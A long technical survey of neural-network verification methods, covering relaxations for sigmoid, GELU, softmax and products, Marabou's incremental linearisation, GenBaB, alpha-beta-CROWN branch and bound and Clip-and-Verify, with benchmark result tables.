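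The simplest encoding has one binary variable per segment, exactly one of which equals 1. A logarithmic encoding numbers the segments in binary and uses one binary variable per digit. It gives each breakpoint a non-negative weight, and z and p(z) are weighted averages of the breakpoints' coordinates. The digits allow only the weights at the two ends of one segment to be nonzero, which requires the numbers of neighbouring segments to differ in a single digit.

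| Error per neuron | Segments | Binaries: one per segment | Binaries: logarithmic | 1,000 neurons: one per segment | 1,000 neurons: logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 14 | 4 | 14,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 42 | 42 | 6 | 42,000 | 6,000 |

A network with 1,000 unstable ReLUs needs 1,000 binaries and has no approximation error. For 1,000 activations approximated with 14 or 42 linear segments each, the logarithmic encoding reduces the number of binaries, but the LP still has a weight for every breakpoint, 15,000 or 43,000 in total. The number of possible segment combinations also stays at 14^1000 or 42^1000.

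Errors also build up from layer to layer. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs with weights of ±0.1 and each input is off by 0.01, their weighted sum can be off by as much as 1. A verifier may therefore need the finer encoding even when the property holds by a wide margin.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, found that using fine-grained piecewise-linear bounds for every sigmoid was much slower than adding detail only where the search needed it. Some of their networks contained 3,072 sigmoids, one for each value in a small colour image. With 14 segments per sigmoid and one binary variable per segment, each of these networks would have needed 43,008 binary variables.

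### Tangents and chords for S-shaped functions

The coarsest useful relaxation has one line above the curve and one below it, which is also what CROWN's backward pass requires. The sigmoid and tanh curve upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z, so the choice of lines depends on the signs of l and u. König, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*, set out the rules that CROWN uses:

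- If l ≥ 0, any tangent between l and u is a valid upper line, and the chord between the two ends is the lower line.
- If u ≤ 0, the chord is the upper line and any tangent is a valid lower line.
- If l < 0 < u, the upper line touches the curve on the positive side, far enough to the right to stay above the curve at l. The lower line touches it on the negative side in the same way. If no suitable point exists between l and u, the chord takes the place of that tangent.

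For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the upper tangent can touch the curve anywhere from about z = 0.92 to z = 2. The tangent at z = 0.92 gives 0.527 at z = 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5, and 0.935 at z = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.881. The tangent at z = 2 is exact there but gives 0.671 at z = 0. As with the lower slope of a ReLU, the best line depends on which output the verifier is bounding.

König and colleagues searched for better tangent points with SMAC, a general-purpose tool for tuning algorithms. SMAC chose two numbers for the whole network, a starting point and a factor by which to move it until the tangent was valid, and kept the pair that gave the best output bound. The average lower bound improved by 25%, and the method certified some images that could not be certified before. An image is certified only if its lower bound is positive, so raising the bound from −10 to −7.5 is not enough.

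Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, give each neuron its own adjustable tangents, which they optimise by gradient steps. Their method, α-sig, needs a formula for the height of a tangent with a given slope α. The derivative of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so the tangent touches the curve where σ(1 − σ) = α, or

σ = ½ ± √(¼ − α).

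The plus sign gives the upper line and the minus sign the lower one. With α = 0.16, for example, the upper line is 0.16z + 0.578, which touches the curve at z = ln 4 ≈ 1.386, where σ = 0.8. The lower line is 0.16z + 0.422. Before the optimisation, α-sig computes the smallest and largest valid slopes for each neuron. These replace the limits of 0 and 1 that α-CROWN uses for a ReLU.

### Shifting a line until it is valid

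GELU doesn't fit these rules because its curve bends downwards at both ends and upwards in the middle. Its derivative also has no simple inverse, so there is no formula for the point where a tangent of a given slope touches the curve. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, present a method, SLiR, that works for any activation with a known limit on its steepness. For a slope m, the upper line is m·z + b, where

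b = max of f(z) − m·z for z between l and u.

For an upper line of slope m, the intercept is the maximum of f(x) − mx over the input interval, where f is the activation function. This is the smallest shift that puts the line on or above the curve. The lower line uses the minimum instead. Every slope gives a valid line when the intercept is computed this way, so the optimiser can change m without a new proof of soundness.

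For sigmoid, tanh and ELU (which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 otherwise), the maximum is at l, at u, or at one of a few points given by a formula. For GELU and similar functions, SLiR encloses the curve between two piecewise-linear functions. It samples the curve and uses the steepness limit to bound how far the function can rise or fall between samples, adding samples where the bound is loosest. SLiR does this once, before the optimisation, so each gradient step only has to compare values at the ends of the linear segments.

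Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN and with three earlier tools that use fixed lines. The table gives the number of images verified out of 100, with the best of the three earlier tools in the third column. Swish is z·σ(z), Mish is z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)) and LiSHT is z·tanh(z).

| Activation and dataset | α-CROWN | Best fixed lines | SLiR | Images on which an attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
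| GELU, digits | 70 | 73 | 75 | 92 |
| GELU, colour images | 14 | 20 | 21 | 60 |
| Swish, digits | 47 | 76 | 76 | 86 |
| Swish, colour images | 5 | 24 | 23 | 61 |
| Mish, digits | 6 | 28 | 66 | 92 |
| Mish, colour images | 1 | 19 | 20 | 60 |
| LiSHT, digits | 9 | 11 | 86 | 95 |
| LiSHT, colour images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56 |

SLiR's largest gain over the best earlier tool was a factor of 7.8, for LiSHT on digits. Fixed lines did almost as well for GELU and Swish. α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation for GELU but breaks Mish down into many elementary functions and relaxes each one, which loosens the result and makes the network effectively deeper. α-CROWN took 16,172 seconds for all the images on the Mish digit network, compared with 6,213 for SLiR, but was faster on the GELU digit network, at 3,488 seconds compared with 5,794.

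SLiR did little better than α-CROWN on the well-studied S-shaped functions. Both verified 33 images on a sigmoid network, and on a tanh network SLiR verified 21 and α-CROWN 20. SLiR's main advantage is that each new activation takes less work to support. Its relaxations take 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 in α-CROWN for the same functions.

### Incremental linearisation in Marabou

Two lines per neuron may be too loose however well the verifier chooses them, and a fine piecewise-linear encoding is too large. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues added a method to Marabou that starts with two lines and adds detail only where a false counterexample shows that it is missing:

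1. Replace each sigmoid with its upper and lower lines from bound propagation, and encode the ReLUs exactly.
2. Run Marabou. If it finds no solution, the property holds.
3. If it finds a solution, compare the output of each sigmoid with the true value at that input. If they all match, the counterexample is real.
4. Otherwise, add a new bound for some of the sigmoids that don't match. Each bound has two linear pieces that meet on the curve at the input in question, and it excludes the false output.
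5. Return to step 2.

Suppose a sigmoid has inputs in [−2, 2] and the upper line is 0.16z + 0.578. Marabou might return z = 0 and h = 0.55, although σ(0) = 0.5. The curve bends upwards to the left of 0, so the chord from z = −2 to z = 0 lies above it. To the right of 0 it bends downwards, so the tangent at 0 lies above it. The new bound is

h ≤ 0.5 + 0.19z for z ≤ 0, and h ≤ 0.5 + 0.25z for z > 0.

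The region below this bent line isn't convex, so the bound adds a case split, a choice between two cases. The bound is equivalent to h ≤ 0.5 + 0.19z + 0.06·ReLU(z), which a solver can handle like any other ReLU constraint. If the false point had been at z = 1, the tangent there would have excluded it without a case split.

Marabou adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. In a small tuning experiment on ten digit instances, where the limit grew by half per round, a starting limit of 10 solved all ten and a starting limit of 50 solved seven. Adding many bounds at once means fewer rounds, but each round takes longer to solve. Wu and colleagues prove that the method is sound, but it is not guaranteed to finish, because there can always be another false point closer to the true value.

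The sigmoids in the main experiment were in the last layer of a generator, a network that alters images, for instance by adding shear or fog. A classifier then labelled the altered image, and the verifier searched for the largest alteration, measured by δ, that could not change the label. For one pair of networks trained on digits, DeepPoly alone proved an average δ of 0.104. Marabou reached 0.139 with branching on the ReLUs and 0.157 with refinement. Refinement increased the average time from 8 seconds to 84, although it averaged only 1.5 rounds.

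They also applied refinement to four sigmoid classifiers, starting from PRIMA's multi-neuron constraints. The number of verified images rose from 52 to 65, from 65 to 75 and from 56 to 63 on three of them, and they reported a rise from 57 to 96 out of 100 on the fourth. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, found through an attack that at most 92 of those 100 images could be robust, so the figure of 96 is probably too high.

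According to the Marabou 2.0 paper by Wu and colleagues, the refinement mode supports only sigmoid and tanh, although developers could extend it to other activations.

### Splitting any nonlinearity with GenBaB

Shi et al.'s GenBaB, which is part of α,β-CROWN, extends branch and bound to curved functions. It splits a neuron's input range [l, u] at a point p and computes new linear upper and lower bounds on [l, p] and [p, u]. A sigmoid stays curved after any number of splits, but its relaxation tightens quickly because halving a segment cuts the bound on the chord error to a quarter.

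The verifier has to choose both a neuron and a split point p. GenBaB chooses the p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. Solving this problem during the search would take too long, so GenBaB solves it in advance for a grid of values of l and u and stores the answers in a table. At each split, it looks up the closest pair. Building the table takes 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for a vision transformer, and the same table is used for every image.

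GenBaB chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each possible split would improve the output bound. It recomputes the lines only for the functions that the neuron feeds directly, which gives a bound on the output as a linear function of that neuron. It then replaces the neuron with its linear bounds in terms of the network's inputs, stored from the first pass. An older heuristic for ReLU networks stops earlier and ignores part of the linear function.

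The table shows selected results for colour-image classifiers and a power-grid benchmark. For the image classifiers, Shi and colleagues removed the instances that plain CROWN could already prove. They also removed or counted separately the instances on which an attack succeeded, so the last column gives the maximum number of instances that a verifier could prove.

| Network | Without splitting | GenBaB | Possible |
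|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 4 | 60 | 100 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 82 | 100 |
| GELU, 4 layers of 500 | 27 | 39 | 100 |
| LSTM, 64 hidden neurons | 9 | 14 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 49 | 67 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 56 | 69 |
| Power flow | 16 | 22 | 22 |

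An LSTM is a recurrent network that contains sigmoids, tanh and products. In the power-flow benchmark, a network proposes an operating plan for power plants, and the verifier checks whether the plan meets physical constraints that involve sines, products and squares.

On the sine network, the basic search verified 9 instances using the older heuristic and splitting each range at its midpoint. The new heuristic raised this to 56, and adding the table of split points raised it to 60. The table helped more on the smaller GELU network, where the three versions verified 64, 74 and 82 instances.

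Most of the gain on the vision transformers comes from their ReLUs. When the search split only ReLUs, it verified 47 and 55 instances on the two transformers in the table, compared with 49 and 56 for the full method. On the power-flow benchmark, it verified 21 of the 22. The feed-forward networks and LSTMs have no ReLUs, so their gains must come from splits on curved functions. On a sigmoid classifier of digits with nine layers of 100 neurons, the number of images verified stayed at 62 with GenBaB. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on the remaining images were too loose for the search to verify them.

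### Softmax

Each softmax output depends on all the scores at once. The first output can be written as

p1 = 1/(1 + e^(x2−x1) + … + e^(xK−x1)),

so it depends only on the differences between the other scores and x1. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, compare several ways to bound it.

Earlier verifiers for transformers used linear bounds at every step of softmax, and each step added error. They bounded each exponential with a chord above and a tangent below, added these up to bound the denominator, and then bounded the reciprocal with another chord and tangent.

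Wei and colleagues instead keep the curved functions wherever a convex solver can handle them, which requires a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. They derive their first pair, the exponential-reciprocal bounds, by the same steps as the linear method. For the second pair, they bound the logarithm of p1, which is the negative log-sum-exp of the differences, −log(1 + e^(x2−x1) + …), and then exponentiate the bounds.

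With two scores, softmax is a sigmoid of their difference, so one can compare the bounds by hand. For differences in [−2, 2], the table gives the bounds on p1 at the point where the scores are equal and the true value is 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, from the ends of the range | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear at every step | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
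| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |
| Best sigmoid tangents | 0.473 | 0.527 |

The linear upper bound is worse here than the constant, and Wei and colleagues observed the same on random softmax inputs. They prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one for any number of scores. Their proof for the lower bounds covers only two scores, and exceptions occur with more. The sigmoid tangents are much tighter than either but apply only to two scores.

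Bound propagation needs linear functions, so Wei and colleagues also use tangent planes to the curved bounds. Each plane replaces the whole softmax bound at once, which avoids the errors that build up in the step-by-step method. They tested this on digit classifiers with self-attention, the mechanism in transformers that uses softmax to weight different parts of the input. On the medium-sized network, with changes of up to 5/256 per pixel, the share of verified images rose from 30% to 71.6%. On the largest, it rose from 13% to 41.2%. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the gain was at most 2.2 percentage points. No version of the bounds was best on every network. Running all of them verified 2,628 of the 4,500 digit instances, while the best one alone verified 2,572.

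Solving with the curved bounds directly takes longer than solving with linear bounds. Bounding the quality of probability estimates from an ensemble of five digit classifiers took about 92 seconds per image with the curved bounds, compared with 11 seconds with linear ones. Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and caution that these times show only that the problems are tractable.

### Products

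Self-attention also multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, as do LSTMs. A MILP can't encode such a product exactly, because its graph is a curved surface. The standard relaxation follows from the ranges of the two factors. If x lies in [lx, ux] and y in [ly, uy], then x − lx and y − ly are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying out (x − lx)(y − ly) ≥ 0 gives

xy ≥ lx·y + ly·x − lx·ly.

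The other three pairs of range limits give one more lower bound and two upper bounds. The four inequalities describe the smallest convex region that contains the graph over the box. For x and y in [−1, 1], they allow any value between −1 and 1 at the centre, where the true product is 0. The largest error is always a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges.

Splitting one factor's range at the midpoint therefore halves the error, and splitting both cuts it to a quarter. GenBaB splits the range of a number instead of the function that uses it. In an LSTM, one number may feed both a product and a tanh, so a single split can tighten both relaxations. To choose the split point, GenBaB adds up the gaps between the upper and lower bounds of all the functions involved.

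Wei and colleagues used existing bound propagation for the products in self-attention and left tight convex bounds on those products to future work. An attention score is a sum of many products, and bounding each one separately ignores the connections between them, just as relaxing each ReLU with its own triangle ignores the connections between ReLUs.

### What "complete" can mean for curved functions

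A verifier can check a ReLU network by working through a finite list of linear cases, but a network with curved activations has no such list. If the verifier keeps splitting every range, the relaxation errors shrink towards zero, so it will eventually prove any property that holds by some margin. The search may continue forever if the worst output exactly equals the limit that the property sets.

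δ-complete SMT solvers avoid this problem by allowing a tolerance δ > 0. Such a solver answers either that the formula has no solution or that it has one after every constraint is loosened by δ. If the property is y ≤ 2.5 and the solver finds no solution to y > 2.5, the property is proven. The other answer may mean only that the constraints come within δ of a violation. A piecewise-linear encoding gives a similar guarantee if its errors add up to less than δ at the output.

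Without a tolerance, it is unclear whether a verification algorithm exists for smooth activations such as tanh. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that decidability in this case rests on contested hypotheses, the best known of which is Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that if the conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. That algorithm would handle sigmoid, tanh and softmax, but not GELU, whose definition involves an integral of the bell curve.

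Bournez and colleagues prove that allowing a tolerance δ brings the problem back into NP. The verifier must return "yes" if some input gives an output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. Either result is acceptable in between. They show that this version is NP-complete even for networks with at most six neurons per hidden layer, if the depth is not limited.

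The problem is in NP because one can guess an input with a short description and compute the output accurately enough to tell the two cases apart. The hardness proof starts from ReLU networks of width four, for which the problem is already hard. With two extra neurons per layer, another activation can approximate a ReLU closely enough that the error fits inside the gap between δ and 2δ.

The theorem covers sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish, ELU and many other activations. The activation must be continuous and non-polynomial, with a continuous, non-zero derivative at some point. Its values and a bound on its steepness must also be computable in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't cover softmax or attention, and Bournez and colleagues list the extension to transformers as an open problem.

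## Branch and bound without an LP solver: α,β-CROWN

A tighter encoding usually reduces the number of nodes in the search tree but makes each node slower to process. α,β-CROWN instead accepts more nodes so that it can process each one faster. For most of its work, it uses a relaxation no tighter than the triangle, bounds each subproblem with a few backward passes through the network instead of an LP, and runs the passes for many subproblems at once on a GPU. The simplex method is hard to run in parallel, whereas a backward pass uses the same matrix operations as neural-network training, which GPUs handle well.

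Xu and colleagues' *Fast and Complete* verifier had already replaced the LP solver with bound propagation, but this lost information. After a split on s ≤ 0, CROWN sets the neuron's output to 0 but still maximises the final linear function over the whole input box, including inputs where s is positive. An LP solver would add s ≤ 0 as a constraint. *Beta-CROWN* takes this constraint into account without an LP.

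### How a split enters the bound

In the small example, s = x1 + x2, t = x1 − x2, a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(t), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Take the output v = a + b + x2 and the subproblem s ≤ 0. CROWN sets a = 0 and replaces b with its upper line, so

v ≤ (t + 2)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1.

The maximum over the square is 2, at x1 = x2 = 1. This point has s = 2, so it lies outside the subproblem.

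Inside the subproblem, −s is never negative. Adding β·(−s) to the right-hand side therefore keeps the inequality valid for every β ≥ 0:

v ≤ (½ − β)·(x1 + x2) + 1.

The maximum over the square is now 2·|½ − β| + 1. If β starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 per gradient step, the bound falls from 2 to 1.5 and then to 1, the true maximum in this subproblem. If the optimiser overshoots to β = 1, the bound returns to 2, which is loose but still correct.

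For a split on s ≥ 0, the verifier adds β·s instead. β is a Lagrange multiplier that penalises violations of the split constraint. Each split neuron has its own β, and the verifier optimises all of them together with the slopes α of the lower lines. In a deeper network, when the backward pass reaches a split neuron's layer, it adds β to the coefficient of that neuron's input, or subtracts it, and then continues to the network's input as usual. With β = 0, the result is the ordinary CROWN bound. One pass takes about as long as before, and the number of passes depends on how many gradient steps the verifier takes.

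### What this recovers of the LP bound

*Beta-CROWN* proves that, for fixed bounds l and u in the hidden layers, the best choice of α and β gives the optimum of the LP with triangle relaxations and split constraints. In practice the verifier stops after a few gradient steps, so its bound at a node may be somewhat looser than the LP bound.

Like α-CROWN, the method can give tighter bounds than that LP by optimising l and u at the same time. Zhou and colleagues note that doing this at every node takes too long, so existing verifiers optimise only the output bound during the search.

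The multipliers also make the search complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each subproblem, and the optimal β gives the exact maximum. Some combinations of splits may contradict each other, however, and plain CROWN can't detect this. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the input r = a + b − 2.5, which CROWN bounds above by 0.5 and so treats as unstable. In the subproblem s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0 and r ≥ 0, the output y = a + b equals 2·x1, and r = 2·x1 − 2.5 is negative for every allowed input. CROWN still returns a bound of 2 on y. With a multiplier for the last split, the bound is

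y ≤ 2·x1 + β·(2·x1 − 2.5) ≤ 2 − β/2,

which falls without limit as β grows. The verifier can therefore close the node, whatever the property. *Fast and Complete* needed an LP solver for such cases.

The proof of completeness assumes optimal multipliers and exact arithmetic, so a program that takes a fixed number of gradient steps could leave a fully split subproblem undecided. In the worst case, k unstable neurons still lead to 2^k subproblems.

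### The small example in five nodes

To prove y ≤ 2.5, the verifier needs the following nodes:

| Node | Linear upper bound on y | Maximum over the square |
|---|---|---|
| Root | x1 + 2 | 3 |
| s ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 |
| s ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 |
| s ≥ 0, t ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| s ≥ 0, t ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 |

At each node, the maximum occurs at an input that satisfies the splits, so their multipliers stay at zero and the bounds equal those of the triangle LP. With the ideal encoding of each neuron, a solver proves the property at the root, so it needs one node instead of five. But the five nodes take only three rounds on a GPU, because the verifier can bound both children of a split together.

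α,β-CROWN processes subproblems in batches, as does BaDNB, the verifier described in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021). BaDNB takes the 100 to 1,600 open subproblems with the worst bounds, chooses a split for each, and bounds all the children at once, up to 3,200 of them. It also runs the network on an input from each bound computation to check whether that input is a counterexample.

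BaDNB adjusts the time per node during the search. Splits deeper in the tree tend to improve the bound less. When recent splits have improved the bound less than extra optimisation steps would in the same time, the verifier takes more steps at each node.

### Half a million cheap nodes

*Beta-CROWN* compares several complete verifiers on convolutional networks for small colour images, with 100 properties per network and a time limit of one hour per property. The table gives averages for the Base network. The last column is time divided by the number of branches, so for the GPU methods it is an average over branches that ran in parallel.

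| Method | Time | Branches | Timeouts | Time per branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle LP, commercial solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2.3 s |
| Tighter single-neuron relaxation, active sets | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% | 32 ms |
| *Fast and Complete* | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% | 5.8 ms |
| BaDNB | 309 s | 38,239 | 7% | 8.1 ms |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR splits | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% | 0.44 ms |
| β-CROWN, FSB splits | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 0.57 ms |

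β-CROWN with BaBSR explored about 500 times as many branches as the LP-based verifier in a tenth of the time. The trees are not directly comparable, because the LP-based verifier ran out of time on 36 properties and its count stops there. The other groups' results also come from their own reports, so the hardware may differ.

The active-set method tightens the relaxation with the subset inequalities for each neuron. On this network, it needed about a fortieth as many branches as β-CROWN with the same splitting rule, but each branch took about 70 times as long, so it was slower overall.

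A GPU helps most when many subproblems are open at once. On the Deep network, β-CROWN with BaBSR splits needed only 205 branches on average and took 6.1 seconds, or 30 milliseconds per branch. FSB splits cut this to 41 branches, but the time fell only to 5.7 seconds. With such small trees, most of the time probably goes to work that doesn't depend on the number of branches.

The same search can be stopped early and used as an incomplete verifier, because the worst bound among the open subproblems is always valid. *Beta-CROWN* compares it, on 1,000 images per network, with methods that use tighter relaxations and little or no search. OptC2V uses the tighter single-neuron inequalities, and PRIMA relaxes several neurons jointly. The last column gives the upper limit on verified accuracy, found by attacks.

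| Network | CROWN | OptC2V | PRIMA | β-CROWN with FSB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ConvSmall | 15.8%, 3 s | 43.6%, 55 s | 59.8%, 42 s | 72.7%, 7 s | 73.2% |
| Digits, ConvBig | 71.1%, 21 s | 77.1%, 102 s | 77.5%, 11 s | 79.3%, 3 s | 80.4% |
| Colour images, ConvSmall | 35.9%, 4 s | 39.8%, 105 s | 44.6%, 13 s | 46.3%, 7 s | 48.1% |

On the smaller digit network, search with a loose relaxation nearly reached the upper limit and took a sixth of PRIMA's time. It beat PRIMA by less than two percentage points on the other two networks, where there was less room for improvement.

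### Choosing the neuron to split

The most direct way to choose a split is to try splitting every unstable neuron, bound both children each time, and keep the best split. This is called full strong branching in mixed-integer programming. A network with six layers of 256 unstable neurons each would need 3,072 bound computations for a single decision.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) proposes BaBSR, which scores all the neurons in one backward pass. Each score estimates how much the output bound would change if that neuron's relaxation became exact. Without bias terms, the score equals the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass times the height of its triangle at zero, −l·u/(u − l). In the small example, the heights and coefficients are all 1, so the verifier can split on either neuron first. If the output were 3a + b, the scores would be 3 and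 1, and the verifier would split on s first. BaBSR ignores how a split changes the coefficients in earlier layers, which makes it fast but inaccurate.

Filtered smart branching (FSB), from De Palma and colleagues, uses such scores only to shortlist candidates. It picks at most two neurons per layer, bounds both children of each with a fast method such as CROWN, and chooses the neuron whose worse child has the best bound. The network with six hidden layers needs at most 24 bound computations per decision. FSB also uses a different score from BaBSR, which favours a neuron if fixing it in one of its two phases should improve the bound a lot. FSB's score favours neurons where both phases should improve the bound, which keeps the tree balanced.

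On the Base network, replacing BaBSR with FSB reduced the number of branches by 59% but increased the time per branch by 28%, so the total time nearly halved. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes FSB as one-level lookahead and as the best heuristic available in α,β-CROWN. For curved activations, α,β-CROWN uses GenBaB's rule.

### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also divide the input box. If it halves the square at x1 = 0 and recomputes the neuron bounds, the left half is proven at once. On the right half, s and t both lie in [−1, 2], and

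y ≤ ⅔·(s + 1) + ⅔·(t + 1) = 4/3·(x1 + 1) ≤ 2.67.

A second cut at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so this tree also has five nodes. Halving x2 first would have been worse, since it leaves a bound of 2.67 on both sides. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe BaBSB, a heuristic that estimates the improvement from splitting each input dimension and picks the best dimension.

Splitting an input tightens the bounds of neurons in every layer. It works well when there are few inputs, and the standard example is ACAS Xu, which has five. For an image with 3,072 input values, halving the range of one value changes very little. De Palma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which input splitting was ineffective on large convolutional networks. The 2019 paper adds that inputs are only a small share of the available splits in such networks, so splitting only inputs limits the verifier's power.

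Splitting neurons leaves at most 2^k linear cases, but a verifier can keep halving an input range forever if the true maximum equals the limit exactly.

PyRAT, another verifier, also splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to its developers' description, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

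### Where a MILP solver remains

α,β-CROWN hasn't given up mixed-integer programming altogether. In the same competition report, its developers describe GPU-based bound propagation and branch and bound as the core of the tool. For smaller networks, they also use a MILP encoding of the network with tight neuron bounds from α-CROWN, a mode they call α-CROWN + MIP. They state that certain benchmarks require a Gurobi licence.

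In this mode, α-CROWN computes the constants l and u of the big-M encoding, and the MILP solver does the search. A small network gives small LPs, so the solver processes each node fairly quickly even on a CPU, and its cuts may keep the search tree small.

A second use of a MILP solver is to tighten the neuron bounds before the GPU search. For several small fully connected digit classifiers, *Beta-CROWN* used 80% of the time budget to compute some of the hidden-layer bounds with a MILP solver, and it reports that the tighter bounds helped. On one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the combined method verified 62% of the images in an average of 103 seconds, while PRIMA verified 42.8% in 301 seconds. The paper doesn't give a result without the MILP bounds, so it is unclear how much they contributed. GCP-CROWN uses a MILP solver in a third way, to generate its cuts.

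### Clip-and-Verify

Fixing the hidden-layer bounds at the root keeps the computation at each node small but wastes information gained from each split. Clip-and-Verify (Zhou, Chavez et al., December 2025) recovers some of this information and is now part of α,β-CROWN.

It tightens the bounds with linear constraints from two sources. When the verifier splits inputs, the constraint comes from the linear bound on the output, such as x1 > 0.5 in the small example. When the verifier splits neurons, each split gives a constraint on the inputs. If a branch requires z ≥ 0 and bound propagation shows that z ≤ g·x + h, then every input in that branch satisfies g·x + h ≥ 0.

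Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box and then re-evaluates the stored linear bounds over it. To shrink the box along each input, it sets the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves the constraint for that input.

A diagonal constraint can remove half the inputs without shrinking the box. The split s ≤ 0 does this in the small example because the remaining triangle touches all four sides of the square. If v = a + b + x2 were the input to a neuron in the next layer, its stored bound from the root would be v ≤ x1 + x2 + 2, and relaxed clipping would leave the maximum at 4.

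Complete clipping adds β·(−s) to the stored bound, as β-CROWN does for the output. This gives v ≤ (1 − β)·(x1 + x2) + 2, which has a maximum of 2 when β = 1. The true maximum in this subproblem is 1, but proving it would require a new backward pass with a = 0, and complete clipping avoids such passes. With one constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of β, and the algorithm finds the exact optimum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time. On networks with many unstable neurons, the verifier applies complete clipping only to those with high BaBSR scores.

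The table shows the number of subproblems and the total time for the verified instances on three benchmarks with input splitting. The lsnc set concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks used in computer systems. The middle column shows results with relaxed clipping applied after each split, so that both children can use their parent's constraint.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
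|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| acasxu | 7.15 million, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96%, but the time fell by only 27% because each subproblem took about 20 times as long. On nn4sys, it removed few subproblems beyond those relaxed clipping had already removed, and the total time was 80% higher than without clipping. The paper's markings suggest that the times without clipping come from the 2024 competition, so hardware may explain part of the difference from those times. The number of verified instances barely changed, rising from 138 to 139 on acasxu and staying the same on the other two.

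On harder control problems, α,β-CROWN finished only with clipping. For a model of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the run without clipping reached the three-day time limit. Relaxed clipping proved the property in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping proved it in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. With a larger input region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

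The next table gives the number of verified instances for benchmarks where the verifier splits neurons. BICCOS, the method that derives cuts from closed subproblems, has slightly lower counts here than in its own paper.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
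| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts helped more than clipping on oval22, which has the smaller networks, but clipping helped more on the two largest sets. Combining them verified the most instances on all four sets. Cuts tighten the relaxation of the output bound, while clipping tightens the hidden-layer bounds that the relaxation depends on, so the two improvements overlap only partly. On a vision transformer, clipping raised the share of verified instances only from 59% to 61%, but it cut the average time from 22 to 10.8 seconds and the number of subproblems by nearly 45%.

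## What the measurements say about the bottleneck

In published measurements, larger networks are not always harder to verify, so the size of the encoding alone does not determine solve time. "Size" can mean the total number of neurons, the number of unstable neurons, the size of the LP at each node, or the number of nodes in the search tree. These often rise together, but a few experiments change one and leave the others nearly fixed.

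### A hard network with 500 ReLUs and an easy one with 107,496

Liao and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on seven ReLU networks with different time limits, using the first 100 images of each dataset. Five are fully connected digit classifiers, named after their layers (5×100 has five layers of 100 neurons), and the other two classify small colour images. The upper limit in the table is the percentage of images on which attacks failed.

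| Network | ReLUs | Upper limit | Verified, 10 s limit | Verified, 2,000 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×100 | 500 | 90% | 33% | 40% |
| 8×100 | 800 | 86% | 23% | 28% |
| 5×200 | 1,000 | 96% | 46% | 50% |
| 8×200 | 1,600 | 91% | 35% | 37% |
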